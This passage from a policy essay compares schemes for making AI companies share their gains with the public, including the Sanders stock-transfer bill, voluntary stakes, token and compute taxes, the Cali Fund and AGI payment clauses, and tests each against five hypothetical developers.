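| Conglomerate | AI services, at 30 times the threshold, plus chips and cloud | Must split off its AI business, which then gives up half its stock |
| Robot maker | Advanced robotics, which has no compute threshold | Gives up half its stock |
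| Legal-assistant firm | AI services, if it develops, distributes or sells a model | Probably gives up half its stock, after a dispute |
| Drug designer | AI services, but at a fifth of the threshold | Probably nothing at first |

The robot maker is the clearest case of a narrow developer that the bill covers. It makes industrial machines that use AI, and its $3 billion in sales is 15 times the receipts threshold. This makes the AI services clause irrelevant, even though the company's models took only 1/200 of the compute specified there. A company that makes robot vacuum cleaners for homes might not be covered, since the definition includes only commercial and industrial uses.

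The Legal-assistant firm would argue that it sells legal help and that the General lab distributes the model. That argument has some merit if selling a model means handing over a copy. Under that definition, hardly any leading lab would be selling its models either, but the labs would still be covered because they develop them. The firm, however, also post-trains the model. If post-training counts as "development", the firm is covered whatever "distribution, or sale" means, because the finished model has taken just over 5×10^26 operations. Even if it doesn't count, the firm's business is surely related to the sale of such a model. The bill could settle this with two sentences, one on post-training and one on products built on another company's model.

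The Drug designer is below the compute threshold for now, but the Treasury Secretary must adjust the threshold every year so that it stays equivalent to 10^25 operations as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the threshold falls to about 3.3×10^24 after one adjustment and 1.1×10^24 after two. After the second adjustment, the company's protein model, at 2×10^24, would count as an AI service, and the company would owe half its stock without having changed anything. The adjustment makes sense for tracking dangerous abilities in general models, but in a revenue scheme with no test for generality, it steadily brings in companies that build specialized models.

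The Drug designer could also be covered earlier if it owned the computers it trained on. A thousand leading chips could train its model in about two months and would draw far less than the 20 megawatts specified in one half of the definition. But the other half covers any site used for AI "at scale", and the bill gives no figure for that, so the company would be less likely to be covered if it rented the chips.

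The definition of a covered company also doesn't mention nationality, so as written it would require a Taiwanese chipmaker with large sales to AI data centres to give half its stock to the US Treasury. The drafters probably meant to cover only American companies, since they added rules to stop companies from escaping by moving abroad, but they should have said so.

### Separating the AI business

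A covered company has 90 days to end all its non-AI business. It may not own or lend to other businesses, share directors with them or enter joint ventures with them. The stock transfer then applies only to the separated AI company, so the public would not own half of the Conglomerate's advertising business.

Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) compares this to separating online from offline business in 1998, shortly before the distinction became hopelessly blurred. The Conglomerate may sell customers the same model that its advertising system uses, and the same chips may run both its chat service and its search engine. Somebody would have to assign the model and the chips to one company or the other within three months.

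The owners would also gain by keeping value out of the AI company. Suppose the advertising business needs the model after the split, and a fair licence would cost it $20 billion a year. If the Conglomerate sets the price at $10 billion a year in a long-term contract before the split, the AI company earns $10 billion less each year and the advertising business earns $10 billion more. The existing owners will have half of the AI company but all of the advertising business, so they gain $5 billion a year at the public's expense. The bill needs to require an outside review of such contracts, just as tax authorities already review deals between subsidiaries.

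One of the separation rules bars an AI company from being "held by any entity engaged in any business" other than AI. Read literally, this would stop insurers and banks from owning even one share, which is surely not what was intended. Restricting only controlling stakes would achieve the rule's purpose.

### A one-time tax that repeats

The company pays by issuing new shares rather than transferring existing ones. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares creates another 100 for the government, which then owns half of the 200. Existing owners keep all their shares, but each share represents half as much of the company as before.

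Sanders calls the tax one-time, but whenever the company later issues shares to investors or employees, it must also issue the same number to the fund for free. This requirement matters most to labs that are still losing money and need new capital.

Suppose a lab is worth $100 billion after the first transfer, split equally between the fund and private owners. It then raises $10 billion from a new investor, bringing its value to $110 billion. The fund must still own half, which is $55 billion, and the new investor expects shares worth the $10 billion it paid. That leaves $45 billion for the earlier private owners, who lose $5 billion while the fund gains $5 billion without contributing anything. Half of every new investment goes to the fund in this way, unless the money raises the company's value by much more than the amount invested.

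By the earlier arithmetic for partial coverage, an investor facing a 50% share would abandon a covered project worth 10 for any exempt one worth more than 5. The bill's breadth makes such exempt projects harder to find within technology, but investors can still move their money to other industries or countries.

The fund could also have trouble paying its dividend. Bernie Sanders's Senate office values the fund at $7 trillion and expects it to pay out 5% a year, or $350 billion, which is a little over $1,000 for each American. Under the bill, no payout may require the fund to sell shares. If the money has to come from company dividends, the covered companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year, because the private owners of the other half of the shares would receive the same amount as the fund. The General lab has no profit to distribute.

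### Does the coverage match the reasons for it?

Critics mostly attack the bill's breadth. R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* lists Dell, IBM, Tesla, Nvidia and Waymo among the companies the bill would cover. The article wrongly states that the tax falls on gross receipts. Receipts only determine which companies are covered, and those companies pay in shares. But the complaint about breadth is fair, because the bill's sponsor describes its targets as the largest AI companies and speaks of fewer than a dozen technology oligarchs.

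Whether the bill is too broad depends on why the public should own a share. Sanders argues mainly that AI companies built their models from humanity's books, music, journalism and code, mostly without permission or payment. This supports a claim on the General lab. It is a weaker reason to take half of the Robot maker, whose models were trained largely on the movements of robots in warehouses, and weaker still for a company that makes network switches. It might support a claim on the Drug designer, which the bill leaves out, because protein models are trained on structures that thousands of scientists worked out and published, often with public money.

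Sanders also argues that AI and robotics threaten people's jobs. That argument applies well to the Robot maker, and to the Legal-assistant firm if law offices hire fewer junior staff. It also applies to many software companies whose models are too small for the AI services clause. A drafter concerned about jobs should perhaps charge the companies that replace workers, while concern about training data is a reason to charge the companies that used it. The bill uses one list for both purposes, which is one reason the list looks arbitrary.

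A third reason is control, since Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down. The fund's commissioners would vote its shares and appoint company directors. With exactly half the votes, they could block a decision but not force one through. The bill also forbids them to use their votes in competing companies in any way that coordinates those companies' competitive conduct. Slowing the General lab and the Conglomerate at the same time seems to fit that description, so the clause may prevent the fund from doing what would help most in a race. An exception for published safety limits would reduce this problem.

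American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban on coordination when all the government's directors have the same goals, and it worries that common ownership would weaken competition. Weaker competition is harmful for most products, but in a race towards dangerous AI, a large shareholder who doesn't mind which lab wins could be useful.

Public ownership also creates a conflict of interest. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* quotes Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who warns that a government can't stay neutral as a regulator of companies it partly owns. If blocking a dangerous model cut the value of an $852 billion lab by 10%, a public fund with half the stock would lose about $43 billion. Officials who had promised voters a yearly cheque would therefore have a reason not to block the model.

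### Is it constitutional?

The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes that if the bill becomes law, companies or their shareholders "may challenge its constitutionality." It doesn't give the grounds for such a challenge or predict who would win.

One likely ground for challenging Sanders's plan is the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, raised this objection before the bill's text came out. The bill's defenders answer that the plan is a tax, and governments don't compensate people for taxes. LPE Project, a left-leaning blog on law and political economy, cites a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells and use them to restore oyster beds.

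The oyster case supports the bill's form of payment but gives less support for the amount, since Maryland took a tenth of the empty shells and no voting rights in the oyster business. A court might also ask whether the charge is really an excise on an activity, as the bill calls it, or a tax on owning property. The Constitution requires direct taxes on property to be divided among the states by population, which would be unworkable here. I expect the bill's coverage to matter to that question, because a charge tied closely to training or selling large models is easier to see as an excise than a claim on half of any company with work related to a data centre.

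### Voluntary stakes from the leading companies

OpenAI has discussed a much smaller transfer. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) describes a Financial Times report that the company would donate 5% of its shares to a public wealth fund. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, Sam Altman proposed that every leading American developer contribute the same share. The Financial Times report named Anthropic, Google and Meta as possible participants, though none had publicly agreed.

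Nobody has published a test for which developers count as "leading". The General lab and the Conglomerate would obviously be asked to take part, and the three narrow developers would not. A definition may be unnecessary when only four or five developers are invited, but it would soon matter to a newcomer unsure whether it also had to give up 5%.

The bigger gap is how to treat companies that only partly work on AI. OpenAI's whole business is AI, so 5% of the company is 5% of its AI business. But suppose the Conglomerate is worth $3 trillion and gets 15% of its sales from AI. A 5% contribution would be $150 billion if it covered the whole company, but $22.5 billion if it covered only AI and the company valued that part by its share of sales. The Sanders bill does address this, though its answer is disruptive.

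The talks were at a very early stage in July, and Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported that a deal would probably need an act of Congress. Investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt or a way to gain favour with the administration. The timing does invite suspicion, because the administration was then deciding when OpenAI could release its strongest models. A 5% stake would also create a smaller version of the conflict above, since the public would lose about $4 billion if a safety decision cut the company's value by a tenth.

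An earlier OpenAI proposal separated the companies that pay into the fund from the companies that the public ends up owning. In the passage quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, policymakers and AI companies would work out together how to provide the fund's initial money. The fund could then invest in both AI developers and other businesses that use AI. That is a good idea for a drafter who can't predict where the profits will go. If the Legal-assistant firm's customers gain more from AI than the General lab does, the public would share in those gains without the drafter having to include law firms in the definition of the AI industry.

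### Taxes on what AI produces

Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) collected ideas from economists and other researchers, without necessarily endorsing them. Several would make AI companies pay, including taxes on tokens or computing power and public funds with stakes in AI. Another idea is a programme for workers who lose their jobs to automation, which could start at about $700 million a year and later draw on a tax on "AI-driven revenues" from companies with a very high market value. The General lab and the Conglomerate together have $100 billion in AI sales, so a 0.7% tax on those sales would cover the programme's initial cost. It would again be difficult to decide which of the Conglomerate's revenues are driven by AI.

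Anthropic (2026) proposed investment accounts for all working-age Americans, which policymakers could fund partly with equity in AI companies. The proposal doesn't define those companies or set a percentage. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* presents new taxes and wider equity-sharing only as possible responses to unprecedented unemployment, not as an offer to pay now.

A token tax is the most developed of these ideas. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, define it as a surcharge on the use of a model, applied at the point of sale. The tax doesn't depend on the developer's size or profit, and in principle covers anyone who sells a model's output. But the definition works best for companies that sell text. The Robot maker's models produce movements in a machine the customer has already bought, so no sale takes place when a robot lifts a box. The Drug designer might sell a protein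 structure, which has no obvious number of tokens. The Conglomerate would pay when customers used its model but not when its own advertising system did, which would encourage large companies to do more in-house.

The Legal-assistant firm could pay twice. Suppose it buys $100 million worth of tokens from the General lab and sells $400 million worth of legal help, with a 5% tax on each sale. The tax yields $5 million on the first sale and $20 million on the second, although lawyers bought only $400 million worth of AI. Brookings argues that token taxes work as consumption taxes when they apply to final users. To get that result, the firm would need a credit for tax already paid, as businesses have under value-added taxes. It would then owe $15 million, bringing the total to $20 million. That still equals its whole yearly profit, so it would have to raise its prices.

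Drafters must also choose whether to tax the number of tokens or their price. A charge of $1 per million tokens would triple the price of a small model that costs 50 cents per million and add 4% to the price of one that costs $25. This favours the most capable models, which should be charged more if the money is partly meant to pay for risk. Companies also split text into tokens differently, so two of them could owe different amounts for the same text. Taxing a percentage of the price avoids both problems.

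The economists Lee Lockwood and Anton Korinek suggest in Anthropic's collection that a token tax suits an economy in which people are the main consumers, but that a tax on computing power and other hardware might work better if AI systems came to consume much of what the economy produces.

A tax on computing power needs no definition of general AI, and it scales well. At the price assumed earlier, about $170,000 for 10^23 FLOP, a 10% tax on each developer's listed training run would come to:

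| Developer | Approximate cost of the run | Tax at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| General lab | $850 million | $85 million |
| Conglomerate | $510 million | $51 million |
| Drug designer | $3.4 million | $340,000 |
| Robot maker | $85,000 | $8,500 |
| Legal-assistant firm | $8,500 | $850 |

The three narrow developers would owe so little that exempting them is hardly worth the trouble. The large labs would pay more than these figures, because they also use computing power for experiments and for serving customers. Lockwood and Korinek accept that such a tax would distort investment, and it would fall as heavily on a cancer researcher's computing as on a chatbot's. I'd still prefer the tax to a long list of covered products. Its main weakness as revenue-sharing is that it depends on what developers spend rather than what they gain, so a lab that wasted a billion dollars on a failed model would pay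 more than a lab that got rich from a cheap one.

### Buying shares instead of taking them

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes spreading ownership without compulsory payments. One or more companies would build AGI, and people, governments and charities worldwide could buy their shares. The host government would regulate safety but promise not to nationalise the companies or impose special punitive taxes on them. Enacting the Sanders bill would break that promise.

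The proposal is about companies that could build AGI, so it doesn't cover any of the three narrow developers. The label doesn't require any company to pay. The government still needs a definition for the protections, so that it knows which companies it has promised not to tax, and every large technology company would want to be included.

In the version with a single AGI company, governments might also help it by restricting competitors' access to advanced chips. The Drug designer uses the same chips, so a narrow developer could also need an exemption from a scheme meant to spread wealth.

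Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient to compare existing stock ownership with ownership of an American government project. The coefficient is 0 if everyone has an equal share and approaches 1 if one person has everything. If all Americans had equal shares in the project and nobody else had any, the worldwide coefficient would be about 0.96, because Americans are 4.2% of the world's population. Bostrom estimates that existing stock ownership is slightly more equal, at 0.90 to 0.92.

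The comparison is fair about geography but somewhat overstates the benefits of share ownership. A poor American would get a full share of a national project and nothing from an open stock offering. Bostrom replies that governments and charities could buy shares for people who can't afford them, and that taxes on dividends would spread some of the gains. But these buyers would pay a price that already reflects the hoped-for profits. A country that buys $10 billion of stock at a fair price gets a windfall only if AGI turns out to be worth more than the market expected.

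### The Cali Fund's list of industries

The Cali Fund covers a different group because it seeks contributions based on the use of genetic data. The terms countries agreed in 2024 list the industries that should contribute: pharmaceuticals, food and health supplements, cosmetics, plant and animal breeding, biotechnology, laboratory equipment for sequencing, and information and scientific services related to genetic sequence data, including AI. The Drug designer belongs to at least one of these industries, regardless of how its model works.

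Contributions depend on a company's industry and size, so nobody has to trace which sequences it used. Tracing would be impractical because researchers download sequences from open databases by the million, and a finished drug or model carries no record of which plant or microbe sequences went into it. A company should contribute if, averaged over three years, it exceeds at least two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. Public research bodies and universities are not expected to pay.

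The Drug designer meets the sales and profit tests. At the fund's indicative rates, it would contribute either 0.1% of its revenue ($600,000) or 1% of its profit ($1.5 million), and would presumably choose the smaller amount. The General lab might also belong on the list if it sold a service for analysing genomes, but it could choose the profit rate and contribute nothing because it makes a loss. A drafter who wants money from growing AI companies should therefore not let them choose between the two rates.

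The schemes in this section divide the five developers in quite different ways:

| Developer | Sanders bill | 5% from leading labs | Tax on text output | Cali Fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General lab | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it sells services using genetic data |
| Conglomerate | AI business only | Yes | Yes, except for its own use | Only if it sells services using genetic data |
| Robot maker | Yes | No | No | No |
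| Legal-assistant firm | Probably | No | Yes, directly or through the lab's prices | No |
| Drug designer | Probably not at first | No | Probably not | Yes |

The Drug designer and the Robot maker swap positions between the first and last columns. Each result follows from why the drafters thought the companies owed the public, and neither required a test of generality.

The fund is still weak because contributions are voluntary. A drug company that gives $600,000 while its rivals give nothing only raises its own costs. Countries could make payment a condition of selling medicines or cosmetics in their markets, but they would have to pass their own laws to do it.

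### When payments depend on AGI

A great deal of money in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI depended on whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). Microsoft first invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to use its technology. Those rights excluded AGI, which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built AGI. OpenAI also came to owe Microsoft a share of its revenue, reportedly 20%.

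This gave OpenAI a reason to announce AGI early and Microsoft a reason to deny it. The charter's definition would not have settled the argument, because "most" economically valuable work could mean most jobs, most tasks or most of the wages people earn, and physical work makes up a large part of all three. In December 2024, journalists reported that the two companies had privately agreed to define AGI as a system able to generate about $100 billion in profit for OpenAI's early investors. Profit is easier to check than generality, but a company could make $100 billion by selling a modest model to a billion people, or lose money on a far more capable one.

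OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. If OpenAI declared AGI, a panel of independent experts would have to verify it. The revenue payments would continue until the panel verified AGI, but would be spread over a longer period. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 and now included models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first.

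A panel of experts is better than letting one party decide, but the companies' announcement didn't define what the experts should look for. Each side would have cared a great deal about who sat on the panel. A 20% share of the General lab's sales would be $8 billion a year, so delaying the panel's decision by six months would be worth $4 billion to the company receiving the money.

In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft stopped tying OpenAI's payments to AGI. The payments now run until 2030 whatever OpenAI's technology can do, at the same percentage and up to a fixed total. To determine when AGI had been reached, the two companies had previously tried a board's judgement, reportedly a profit figure, and then a panel of experts. Both were well advised and had direct access to the models. The change was part of a wider deal that also made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive, so the problem of defining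 AGI may not have been the only reason for it, but it is still evidence against putting AGI in a payment clause.

A public scheme would have the opposite problem if payments began when AGI arrived. The developer would have an incentive to deny that AGI had arrived, and it would control most of the evidence. With $8 billion a year at stake, the General lab could afford to fund many papers arguing that its model still lacked some essential human ability.

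If a drafter must tie payments to progress, many small steps would be safer than one large one. If the share of revenue rose from zero to 20% in twenty equal steps, each linked to a published score, disputing one step would save the General lab $400 million a year instead of $8 billion. The lab might still dispute it, but an error by the testers would cost much less, and the public would start receiving some money long before anyone agreed on what AGI was.
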